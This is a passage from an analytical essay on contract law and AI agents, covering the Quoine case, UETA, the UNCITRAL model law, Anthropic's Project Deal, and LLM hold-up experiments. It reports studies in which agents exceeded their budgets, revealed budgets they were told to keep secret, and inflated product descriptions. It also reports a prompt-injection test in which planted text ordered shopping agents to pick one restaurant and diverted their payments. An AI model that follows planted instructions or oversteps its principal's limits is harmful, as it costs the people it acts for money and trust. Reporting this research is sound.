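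Quoine would have won under this test. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and Boonen could have seen within a second that nothing extraordinary had happened to the price of ether. He had said his fallback was for "unfathomable" market events, but nobody suggested one had occurred. Lord Mance also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since the trades would have been just as plainly wrong if a mouse had eaten through the Quoter's cable.

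The majority's best argument against him is that he lets traders review a deal after they agreed to trade without review. His remedy may also come too late in a fast market. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that those sales should prevent the reversal, but somebody would make that argument in another case.

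Still, his test relies on better evidence, because market prices are public, whereas the majority's test depends heavily on one man's account of why he chose a number. But his test works best when there is a market price to compare. A judge deciding whether a clause about legal costs was an obvious error would have no figure like 0.04 to compare it with.

Fu, in *Algorithmic Contracts*, criticizes the majority for leaving traders to protect themselves by contract when they usually have to accept the exchange's standard terms. This criticism carries little weight here, because Quoine wrote the terms, but it would matter if a customer's own program had failed. Fu's other criticism is more serious. It borrows a distinction from Low and Mik between writing the code and setting the commercial parameters. Boonen, who was both B2C2's programmer and a director, did both, but most complex trading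 programs are written by several programmers following someone else's instructions, and many firms buy their software ready-made.

### When nobody chose the price

Suppose the facts were the same, except that B2C2 had used an AI agent running on a language model, with instructions to keep trading and avoid losses. The order book empties, and the agent offers ether at 10 bitcoin.

The majority's test now has nobody to apply to. The engineers who trained the model had no view about the price of ether on Quoine's exchange, and the person at B2C2 who wrote the instructions had no particular price in mind. Low and Mik's distinction doesn't help either, because nobody set the parameter. A judge who applied the test anyway would find that no one had the necessary knowledge, and the defense would fail. A company could then avoid the law of mistake by replacing its fixed rules with a language model.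 Low and Mik had warned against giving automated traders this kind of immunity, and the majority had designed its test partly to meet that concern.

The judges had tied the test to deterministic programs, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* (Tan, 2022) describes the gap this leaves. Tan calls a system non-deterministic if it keeps learning after deployment, so that it may later respond differently to the same input. On this definition, a neural network is deterministic if its weights (the numbers that govern its output) are fixed before deployment. That would unhelpfully put many language models in the same category as Boonen's software. Determinism mattered in *Quoine* because it let the judges trace a price to a person's choice, but making a language model's output repeatable doesn't mean a person chose it.

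Now suppose the agent also notices the error. The pump parts are a clearer example here because that error is about a contract term. The supplier told its agent to charge the list price of $40, but the agent quoted $4. The buyer's agent writes in its log that the supplier has probably dropped a zero, and accepts the quote without mentioning the error to the supplier.

If an employee had written that note, the supplier would have an excellent case. Lawyers call knowingly accepting a mistaken offer "snapping up", and it is the typical example of actual knowledge. But the majority in *Quoine* looked for the knowledge of a programmer or of "the person running the algorithm", and the buyer's purchasing manager was asleep. A judge can treat willful blindness as knowledge, but Tan explains that this requires having a real reason to suspect a mistake and deliberately not asking about it. A manager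 who received no alert had no reason to suspect one. It would be different if she had turned the alerts off to avoid seeing them.

The agency rule on a legal agent's knowledge could fill the gap, if judges were willing to apply it to software. They would also have to decide whether the log is reliable evidence of why the agent accepted. Lord Mance's test requires neither step, because a reasonable buyer that paid $40 for the same part last month would know that $4 was wrong, whatever the log contains.

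Finally, suppose the buyer's software pays the invoice without anyone looking at the price, so the manager doesn't discover the mistake. This makes no difference under the majority's test, because anything people learn after the contract is irrelevant. It could matter to Lord Mance, who thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall once it had recognized the error. The supplier could write to tell the manager, but the letter might not arrive for months. By then the buyer may have built the parts into pumps and based the pumps' price on what it paid, so undoing the purchase would cause it a real loss. Even under Lord Mance's more generous test, a company that doesn't check its AI agent's purchases may end up in a stronger position than one that does.

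### Proposals for AI systems

Tan expects that actual knowledge will be very hard to prove against the user of a non-deterministic system, and that equity will therefore become the main route to relief. He proposes changing what counts as constructive knowledge (what a party ought to have known) and as unconscionable conduct. Under a broader view of constructive knowledge, a judge might ask whether a careful buyer would have set its agent to report a price 90% below the last one.

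Changing the rule on knowledge would not be enough for the supplier to win. In *Digilandmall.com*, an earlier case about a pricing error, the Singapore court reasoned that people act unconscionably only if they know the facts that make their conduct unconscionable. The purchasing manager knew none of those facts, so the supplier would still lose unless judges relaxed that requirement too.

Giancaspro (2022), in *I, Contract*, raises an earlier obstacle by distinguishing a program's errors from its unwelcome decisions. In his example, the owner of a smart coffee machine has told it to order a certain number of pods at a time, but it predicts that she will drink more coffee in winter and orders extra. The code is working and the machine could conceivably have placed such an order, so it is difficult to call the result a mistake. Giancaspro concludes that the doctrine of mistake usually won't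 help in such cases under American, English or Australian law, and that the parties should decide in their contract who bears the risk.

Whether the $4 quote counts as a mistake depends largely on the supplier's instructions to its agent. If the supplier told the agent to charge the list price, the agent departed from its instructions and the quote looks like an error. If the supplier told it to do whatever was needed to win the order, $4 may just be a bad decision. A company can't escape a contract because it used poor judgment, and it is hard to see why it should be treated better for delegating that judgment to software.

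### What section 10 of UETA would do

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors that occur when parties exchange electronic records, and it gives the most protection to human beings. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100, and the seller's program gives her no chance to correct the order, she can cancel it. To do so, she must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

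None of this helps the pump supplier, because no individual made the $4 error. The drafters' comment treats an error by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls under other parts of the section.

One of those parts could help a great deal if the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes or errors. Suppose the two companies had agreed that whoever received a quote would compare it with the previous order and query any large difference. If the supplier followed the procedure and the buyer's agent didn't, the supplier could avoid the $4 price, because the query would have exposed the error. The drafters reasoned that a party that skips the procedure is in the best position to prevent the problem. The supplier wouldn't have to prove what anyone at the buyer knew, which makes this the most useful part of the section for two AI agents. But the companies must have agreed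 on the procedure beforehand, and a judge might decide that a badly chosen price isn't the kind of error the section covers.

Under section 10, the ordinary law of mistake applies if the parties have not agreed on a procedure. In California, at least, that law depends less than Singapore's on whether the other party knew of the mistake, as the case of the misprinted Jaguar advertisement showed. The dealer in that case stood to lose $12,000, a little under a third of the car's correct price. The pump supplier would lose $36,000, nine-tenths of the correct price for its pumps. The hard part for the supplier would be showing that it had not accepted the risk of such errors when it let a language model quote prices without a minimum.

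### What the UN model law would do

Countries that want a newer statute can adapt the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. The guide suggests that judges consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The $4 quote would therefore be attributed to the supplier, even if the supplier rented the AI agent from another company.

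Attribution doesn't settle what the supplier intended or what the buyer knew. The drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind that would have let judges consider the system's design and the circumstances of its use, similar to the majority's approach in *Quoine*. They dropped the rule because the legal requirements and possible situations varied too much, and left the matter to judges.

Article 8 is an optional provision on unexpected actions, which UNCITRAL wrote mainly with non-deterministic AI in mind. It prevents a party from relying on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action, and the relying party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected. According to the guide, the article can apply even when a system runs exactly as designed. That avoids the majority's difficulty in *Quoine* over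 whether a price that two working programs produced could be a mistake.

The supplier would probably win under Article 8, because the buyer had paid $40 before and ought to have known that $4 was not what the supplier expected. It doesn't matter whether the buyer's agent noticed or whether the manager found out. The rule was written for transactions that no person reviews, so accepting a buyer's argument that a reasonable person in its situation would also have been asleep would defeat the rule's purpose.

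The supplier would have the most trouble showing that it could not reasonably have expected the quote. Language models are known to make strange errors, and a judge might think that a company that set no minimum price should have expected such an error sooner or later. This condition becomes harder to meet as people better understand how these systems fail.

The article could also remove a single term. Suppose the buyer's agent had accepted the clause letting the supplier double the price after acceptance. The buyer could argue that it had no reason to expect its agent to agree to this, and that the supplier must have known that. If the buyer succeeded, the supplier could not rely on the clause, but the rest of the purchase might stand.

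Article 8 might have made no difference in *Quoine*. It applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and under the UNCITRAL guide, a trading platform's rules may count as such an agreement. B2C2 would have cited the clause that made filled orders irreversible.

Companies can write their own rule instead of waiting for legislators. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard clauses for the European Law Institute, which had not approved the May 2026 version. The pump supplier could add a clause to its standard terms that lets it cancel any order priced at less than half the list price. Quoine had written a similar clause but couldn't rely on it because it hadn't drawn its customers' attention to it. The supplier's terms would go to an AI agent that processes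 every line but may report none of them to its principal, and a judge would have to decide whether giving the terms to the agent is enough notice.

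## Project Deal: when one side has the weaker agent

The law of mistake can help a party whose AI agent made an error, but not one whose agent worked properly and got a worse deal than a better agent would have. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much money that disadvantage cost. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, set up a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold its employees' belongings.

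### A market run by agents

Sixty-nine people in the San Francisco office volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers went into the agent's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without going back to the volunteers for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way outside an experiment.

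The company ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know about this difference, and they learned which market was the real one only after a survey. In the real market, where every agent ran on Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

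Contract formation would cause little trouble here, because the volunteers had agreed to swap goods on whatever terms the agents reached, and Toomey accepts that kind of prior human agreement. The agents' authority is less clear. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* points out that the agents had only a general mandate from a brief interview, and that nobody authorized any particular sale.

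Every agent in the real market ran on Opus, so nobody lost real money because the other side had a stronger model. The evidence on unequal agents comes from the two mixed markets, where the deals were simulated.

### What the weaker model cost

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Anthropic compared sales of the same item across all four markets and estimates that an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is about a fifth of the $12 median price.

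Some gaps were much wider. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Random assignment of models makes these figures more reliable than a comparison of people who had picked their own. But it did not randomize which deals went through. If the Opus agents were better at finding promising trades, the price estimates may overstate how much better they bargained.

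Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their overall results higher in the Opus market and 11 in the Haiku market. That split could easily be chance, but with only 28 people, a real preference could also go undetected.

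The survey did show participants their results from all four markets side by side, which gave them a better chance of noticing the gap than an ordinary customer would have. In a real market, someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 never finds out that a stronger agent could have sold it for $65.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explains nearly all of the gap. Buyers who had asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents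 perform. If the finding holds up, a person with a weaker model can't compensate by telling it to bargain hard.

These results come from volunteers who worked together, traded cheap belongings and used one developer's models. They had little reason to take advantage of a colleague's agent, and businesses dealing with strangers would have more.

### Overpaying and being misled

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from three families by having them bargain in pairs over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Compared with deals that had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, on both sides, weaker sellers took in 7% to 14% less, while weaker buyers paid only 1% to 2% more. In Project Deal, weaker sellers and weaker buyers were at about the same disadvantage,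 so how much money a weak agent loses probably depends a good deal on the market.

Some agents ignored their limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had an out-of-budget rate of nearly 12%, and sellers sometimes accepted less than the goods had cost them. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, several models stayed within it but paid more than retail, even though they had been told the retail price. Often the seller had asked about the budget early on, and the buyer had revealed it despite an instruction not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price close to that figure. Buyers with larger budgets also won smaller discounts, because they tended to accept the first price they could afford.

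Leaving the budget out of a buyer agent's instructions may not keep it secret. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buyer agent a description of a shopper, such as a consultant who flies a lot, but no dollar figure. The agent discussed headphones with a seller's agent, and another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the shopper would pay. Its estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the maximum the researchers had chosen for each description, which ranged from $50 to $500. When the agent had an exact budget and an order to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only about 21 cents per dollar. Removing every reference to the shopper's job and lifestyle from the conversations made little difference, because the agent's questions and hesitations still reflected them. However, the estimating model may have shared the researchers' assumptions about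 what consultants spend, and real consultants vary in how much they would pay.

A seller's text can also affect which business gets the sale. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market where customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid. Every model favored the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers added false claims to some businesses' descriptions, including a Michelin listing, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, planting text that a model may mistake for instructions. One description told customers' agents that they must always select that restaurant.

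GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of these tactics, and the planted instructions often diverted all of their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them, but in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time, so a model that is hard to deceive may still make poor purchases.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a fake award would probably fool fewer of today's models. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) introduces a negotiation benchmark, *AgenticPay*, in which current models showed some resistance to obvious exploitation of contract terms. But differences between models remain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that flagship models bargaining in a simulated supply chain captured 98.9% of the possible gains from trade, while the lowest tier captured 91.0%. These are the two sides' combined gains, so some of what a weak agent loses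 doesn't go to the other side.

Misleading text doesn't require a dishonest seller either. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents wrote descriptions of data tools for buyer agents to choose from. They were told to get their tool selected more often, and their instructions didn't mention honesty or competitors. With all five models tested, the descriptions ended up claiming more data fields than the vendors' original descriptions did. Gervais and Nay's point about liability for an agent's false statements would apply to these vendors.

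A person with a weak agent may still do better than a person with none. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market with hidden fees. Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers kept their terms fixed. The savings fell to $8.70 after sellers adapted, mainly by raising the daily rate. There was no detectable extra cost for renters without an assistant. Assistants normally helped renters cancel an unwanted add-on in time in 97% of cases, but sellers could cut that to 13% by accepting cancellations only by phone. The simulated renters read the fine print on most days, which real customers almost never do, so the dollar figures may not hold in real markets.

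### The test from *Williams*

A person who did badly in one of these ways might argue that the deal was unconscionable. In the leading American case, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on installments from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington, D.C. A clause in the store's printed form spread each payment across everything she was buying there, so she owned nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. By early 1962 she had reduced her debt to $164. That April the store sold her a stereo for $514.95, knowing that she supported seven children on $218 a month from the government. She soon defaulted, and the store tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

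The lower courts thought they had no power to help Williams. Judge J. Skelly Wright disagreed in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965) and set out a test that requires both "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party and terms that are unreasonably favorable to the other.

A judge decides whether there was a meaningful choice by looking at all the circumstances. Gross inequality of bargaining power can count against it, as can a party's lack of education, deceptive sales practices or important terms buried in fine print. Wright also adopted a strict standard from the scholar Arthur Corbin, under which the terms themselves fail if they are "so extreme as to appear unconscionable" by the business practices of the time and place. He sent the case back to the trial court for findings without deciding whether the store's contracts failed this test. Judge John Danaher dissented.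 He thought Williams seemed to have known exactly where she stood, and that the court should be cautious about a kind of credit that thousands of people used.

Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code is similar. Under the version from the New York State Senate, the judge considers whether the contract was unconscionable when the parties made it. The test in the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes, is whether the clauses were "so one-sided" as to be unconscionable in their commercial setting.

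### Small losses that nobody notices

The ordinary Project Deal sale easily passes the test. Second-hand sellers often take a few dollars off a $12 item, so a discount of that size isn't extreme. Haiku sold the ruby for little more than half of what Opus got, but even that was only $5 below the asking price. A stronger negotiating model is also a form of bargaining power, and under the Code's comment, greater bargaining power alone isn't enough to undo a deal.

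Repeating a small overpayment many times doesn't make it much easier to recover in court. If the procurement agent in Hoffman and McCormack's scenario had overpaid by $2.45 on each of its 12,000 purchases, the company would have lost $29,400, which is enough to justify a lawsuit. But hundreds of suppliers would each have received a small part of that money. Under the statute, a court decides whether a particular contract or clause was unconscionable when the parties made it, so later purchases can't make an earlier one unfair. A class action, which suits a harsh clause repeated in every contract, works badly against a slightly high price that is lawful each time.

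Some courts accept less of one element when there is more of the other. *Sliding Scales of Justice?*, a student note in the *California Law Review*, says California's courts have generally avoided finding unconscionability unless the terms themselves were significantly unfair, though recent cases suggest this is changing. The note argues that an unfair process should sometimes be enough on its own. That rule would help a customer whose agent ordered dinner because of a planted instruction, even if the price was normal. It wouldn't help the bike's owner, because nobody did anything improper to the Haiku agent.

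The doctrine is better suited to losses that nobody notices than to small losses. The comment that the D.C. Council publishes cites a 1937 Utah case in which a contract for a shipment of ketchup set a time limit for complaints. The defects showed up only under a microscope, and the court refused to apply the limit to them. Suppose an online marketplace gives users seven days to dispute anything their agents buy. A user could argue, by analogy, that the limit shouldn't cover a loss she could have discovered only by repeating the negotiation with a different model. If she won that argument, she could complain after the seven days, but she would still need valid grounds for the complaint.

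### Whose choice counts

The first part of the test is whether a party had a meaningful choice. In a deal between agents, "party" could mean the software or the person behind it.

If a judge applied the test to the software, almost every deal would pass. The Haiku agent that sold the bike could see the whole conversation, faced no hidden terms and could have waited for another buyer. Wright made education relevant, but it mattered because Williams herself stood to lose her furniture. Haiku had nothing to lose, so a small model isn't comparable to a person with little schooling.

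The bike's owner never saw the offer, so she had no chance to understand it. But she had handed the job to an agent, and Wright accepted that people who sign without knowing the terms ordinarily take the risk of a one-sided bargain. He made an exception for people with little bargaining power and therefore little real choice. Someone who delegates her shopping or selling makes her real choice earlier, when she decides which agent to use and what to tell it. Project Deal assigned models randomly and in secret, so its participants had no say over which one they got. A shopper who relies on a free assistant because she can't afford a better one has some choice, but perhaps not much.

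It makes more sense to examine the person's choice, because she bears the loss. But the other party may have done nothing wrong. Walker-Thomas wrote its own form and knew how little Williams had to live on, whereas someone who buys a second-hand bike has no control over the seller's model and may not know what it is. Neither the statute nor Wright's test expressly requires such knowledge, but a judge would have good reason to hesitate before canceling an innocent buyer's purchase. The case would be stronger against a retailer that had programmed its agent to detect weak models and charge their users more. Even then, a 2% markup would probably not be extreme enough.

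### Shadow principals

A shopper who chooses her agent carefully may still not know whose interests it serves. Christina Lee calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals". These companies have a lasting and largely hidden influence over what an agent does while it is supposedly acting for its user. Riedl and Desai's shopping agent, for example, bought the more expensive item because of an arrangement with the seller. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that a developer can build in such a preference through a system prompt and software connections that the user never sees. According to Lee, agency law has no category for such a developer, so judges lack a clear basis for imposing duties on it. She would adapt existing duties, such as a legal agent's duty of loyalty, to cover developers.

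Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, also count platforms and advertisers as shadow principals. Advertising pays for much of the web because people see the ads. If agents do the browsing, Stocker and Lehr expect that companies may spend their advertising money on influencing AI development instead. *AI Agents are not ready* adds the firms that host the models, and argues that agency law's model of one principal and one agent no longer fits when so many parties shape what the software does.

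Retailers already have their own assistants. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't, according to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to use it. Shoppers can at least guess that Walmart's assistant serves Walmart's interests, but they have less warning about an assistant that a developer presents as the shopper's own.

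In Project Deal, Anthropic was a shadow principal on both sides of every sale. It had trained the models, set the agents' instructions, and secretly chosen at random who would get the weaker model. This double role did no obvious harm because Anthropic had no stake in who bought what. A company that ran both agents and took a commission on each sale would earn more from high prices and quick agreements, so it would have little reason to correct a buyer's agent that took the first offer.

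Unconscionability is a poor remedy for this, because a judge who refuses to enforce the purchase takes the sale away from the seller and does nothing to the developer. That may be fair if the seller paid for the preference, and the buyer could then argue that the seller helped deprive her of a meaningful choice. But she would also have to show grossly unfair terms, and Riedl and Desai's shopper, who overpaid by $25, could not. A disloyalty claim against the developer would suit her better because it wouldn't depend on an extreme price, but a court or legislature would have to accept something like Lee's proposal.

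Disclosure is another possibility. *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, The Regulatory Review, 2026) proposes standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that would reveal which sources a shopping agent consults and whether it favors affiliated sellers. A 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions. Labels and records could expose a hidden commission, but neither proposal calls for a comparison of how well the models bargain. The bike's owner would need one to learn that a different model would have sold her bike for $65.

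## The hold-up experiment: terms that protect people but not agents

In Project Deal, a stronger agent won its owner a larger share of a sale. But bargaining between two strong agents can leave their owners with less to share. This can happen when one side has to spend money before the two agree on a price, as with Hart's power plant and its coal mine. Economists have proposed contract terms to deal with this hold-up problem. In a 2026 experiment, a term that helps when both parties are people did not help AI agents.

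### A unit that fits one aquarium

The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out that a buyer may have many possible suppliers before it signs a contract and only one afterwards. He called this the "fundamental transformation". *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade* explains that the buyer and supplier are then tied to each other.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, worked out what happens when two companies have an incomplete contract. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) summarizes the standard account. When the companies renegotiate, each gets part of the benefit of what the other has invested since signing. Both expect this, so both invest too little. One solution is for one company to buy the other, which is why much of this theory concerns ownership. Companies that want to stay separate need a contract that protects their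 investments.

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests such contracts in a small game. In one version, an aquarium may buy a seawater treatment unit from a vendor. A standard unit is worth $10,000 to the aquarium. At a cost of $8,000, the vendor can adapt it to the filter fittings in the aquarium's tank walls, which raises its value to $22,000. The work is worth doing because it adds $12,000 of value, more than it costs. Nobody else wants the unit, adapted or not. The aquarium can see whether the vendor has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so a contract can't make the price depend on the adaptation.

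Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, from the last decision to the first, assuming that each side always does what pays it most. Without a contract, the vendor makes the last decision. The aquarium has named a price, and the vendor must take it or keep a unit that it can't sell to anyone else. If the vendor has adapted the unit and the aquarium offers $1,000, accepting leaves the vendor $7,000 down and refusing leaves it $8,000 down, so it accepts. The aquarium can predict this, so it offers $1,000. The vendor, deciding earlier whether to adapt the unit, can predict that it will get about $1,000 either way. It therefore leaves the unit as it is, and the aquarium gets a standard unit for almost nothing.

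Now suppose the contract gives the aquarium an option to buy the unit for $15,000 after seeing it, and rules out any sale if the aquarium doesn't use the option. The aquarium won't pay $15,000 for a standard unit worth $10,000, but it will for an adapted one worth $22,000. The vendor therefore adapts the unit, and each side comes out $7,000 ahead.

This protection disappears if the aquarium can let the option lapse and name its own price. The option gives the aquarium a right to buy but no duty, so letting it lapse breaks no promise. Once the vendor has spent its $8,000, the aquarium does best by offering $1,000, and the vendor accepts for the same reason as before. The vendor can foresee this, so it doesn't adapt the unit. In theory, a renegotiable option is no better than having no contract.

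Renegotiation does less damage when an investment benefits the party that makes it, for example by lowering the vendor's own costs. The aquarium's unit is a harder case because all the extra value goes to the other party.

### What people did

The numbers in the game come from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), an experiment in which 960 participants played in pairs, as seller and buyer, for money. Sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract, although in theory none should have. They invested in 90.9% of pairs with the binding option and 67.2% with the renegotiable option.

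Some sellers invested when doing so could only lose them money. In one version, the contract fixed the price at 15 euros whether or not the seller spent 8 euros improving the item. Of the 64 pairs, 46 signed this contract, and in 15 of those the seller spent the money anyway.

Concern for the other person could explain why people invest without a contract, but it doesn't easily explain the rise from 41.5% to 67.2%. A buyer who lets the option lapse is in the same position as one who never had a contract, so a generous buyer should be equally generous in both cases.

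Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract served as a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore published in 2008. On this view, a contract affects what each side feels entitled to. A seller who has signed a contract with a price of 15 may find an offer of 1 insulting and turn it down, even though that costs him money. A buyer who expects this reaction will offer more, which can make it worthwhile for the seller to invest.

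Other experiments have found that contracts change how people bargain. *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) compared people renegotiating a contract with people who faced the same choices but had no earlier contract. Sellers with a contract asked for markups 45% lower. *To Choose or Not to Choose* (Erlei and Reinhold, 2012) re-ran the experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder and also found reference-point effects, but its participants differed substantially in how they held back cooperation. The effect appears to be real, but its form probably depends on the setting.

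### What the agents did

Yao and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play the same game in 96 business scenarios, from aquariums to wind farms. They told each agent to maximize its principal's profit. Each agent saw the other's moves but not its reasons, and didn't know which model it was facing.

Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the binding option, but in none of the 288 with the renegotiable option or the 288 with no contract. In another 288 games, the instructions included $15,000 as a common but non-binding price, and no seller adapted the unit. When the contract fixed the price at $15,000 regardless of the work, every buyer refused to sign.

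| Contract | Total value if both sides follow the theory | Human pairs that invested | AI pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | $0 (the buyer won't sign) | 23.4% | 0% |
| Binding option | $14,000 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | $10,000 | 67.2% | 0% |

An Opus seller with the renegotiable option explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." (The agents counted in thousands of dollars.)

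This left open whether the sellers were too pessimistic, because the buyers never had an adapted unit to bid on. The researchers therefore told new buyer agents that the seller had adapted the unit and asked what they would pay. None offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000, and none used the option.

Opus buyers that had already played the opening stage of the game were sometimes more generous. They offered at least the cost of the work in 11 of 64 cases without a contract, but in only 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. On average, buyers offered at most about $1,430 more for an adapted unit than for a standard one, far short of the $8,000 the work would have cost. There were few generous offers, but they give no sign that the contract made buyers more generous, as it seems to do with people.

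The sellers would have accepted these low offers. In a further test, the researchers told each seller agent that it had already adapted the unit and offered it either $1,000 or half the cost of the work. All 768 sellers accepted, with or without a contract. One Opus seller correctly noted that in a one-time deal, "rejecting buys no future leverage". But on Hoppe and Schmitz's account, human sellers are protected by the risk that they will reject a low offer.

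The agents showed one faint sign of the human pattern. In games where they gave no written reasons, Opus sellers rejected 21 of 65 offers of zero with the renegotiable option and only 2 of 96 without a contract. But rejecting zero costs the seller nothing, and a buyer could avoid rejection by offering $1,000.

The instruction to maximize profit doesn't explain the results, because sellers made the same choices about adapting the unit when the researchers removed that instruction. Their choices also stayed the same when the researchers described the deal in ordinary business language, without payoff formulas. In some of those games, the researchers also left out the sentence saying that the two firms would never deal with each other again, and still no seller adapted the unit without a binding option.

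A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, played against Sol with nearly the same results. One DeepSeek seller adapted the unit without a contract, expecting the buyer to pay the full $22,000. The buyer offered $1,000, and the seller accepted and lost $7,000. Across all these versions, only two of the 5,194 sellers that reached the decision adapted the unit without a binding option.

### Changing the prices

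The agents could have produced these results with a rule of thumb, such as always investing when the option is binding. To check this, the researchers changed the numbers so that investing would lose money even with a binding option.

In one game, a standard unit was worth $14,000 to the buyer and the option price was $10,000. The buyer would buy the standard unit at that price, so the seller had no reason to spend $8,000 adapting it. In another, the seller would have had to spend $30,000 to win a sale at $21,000. In other games, the option price was higher than the value of even an adapted unit, so the buyer would never use the option.

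Of the 185 sellers that faced a decision like this, 184 left the unit as it was. The exception, an Opus seller, expected the parties to renegotiate the price, although the contract ruled that out. The sellers were clearly responding to the numbers, not just to the presence of an option.

In other games, the seller named the price. Without a contract, every seller now adapted the unit and asked for $21,000 or $22,000, and every buyer paid. With the renegotiable option, no seller adapted it. The buyer could have used the option to get an adapted unit for $15,000, which would have left the seller with $7,000 after its costs. A seller that left the unit as it was could charge $9,000 or $10,000 for it. In these games, the contract was worse than no contract because it took away the seller's reason to adapt the unit.

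### What the two companies lose

An agent that follows the theory can still be a good negotiator. Given what the buyers were willing to pay, a seller that adapted the unit would usually have lost about $7,000. With the binding option, the agents did slightly better than people, because about one human pair in eleven failed to invest.

A standard unit creates $10,000 of value. An adapted one creates $22,000 and costs $8,000, which leaves $14,000. If there is no binding option and both agents act as the theory predicts, the two companies together lose $4,000, or 29% of what the deal could have been worth. At the rates Hoppe and Schmitz found, a renegotiable option would lead to about 26 more investments per 100 deals between humans than no contract would, but to no additional investments between the agents.

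The buyer may not object to this, because it makes $9,000 if it pays $1,000 for a standard unit but only $7,000 under the binding option at $15,000. A lower option price, such as $11,000, would solve this. The buyer still wouldn't want a standard unit at that price, but it would make $11,000 on an adapted one and the seller would make $3,000. Both would do better than without a contract. The researchers wrote the contracts in these games, so the results don't show whether agents would have found such a price themselves.

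The companies would also have to make the option binding. In the game, the rules prevented any sale after the option lapsed. Real companies can normally agree to change their contract, and both would want to if the option lapsed, because the buyer has a use for the unit and the seller has no other customer. The buyer could configure its agent never to offer anything but the option price. But it could change that setting once the seller had spent its money, and the seller would have no way to check.

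A seller could also try to reproduce the human reaction by instructing its agent to refuse any offer below $15,000. This would work only if the buyer's agent believed that the instruction existed and that nobody would change it.

### How far the result goes

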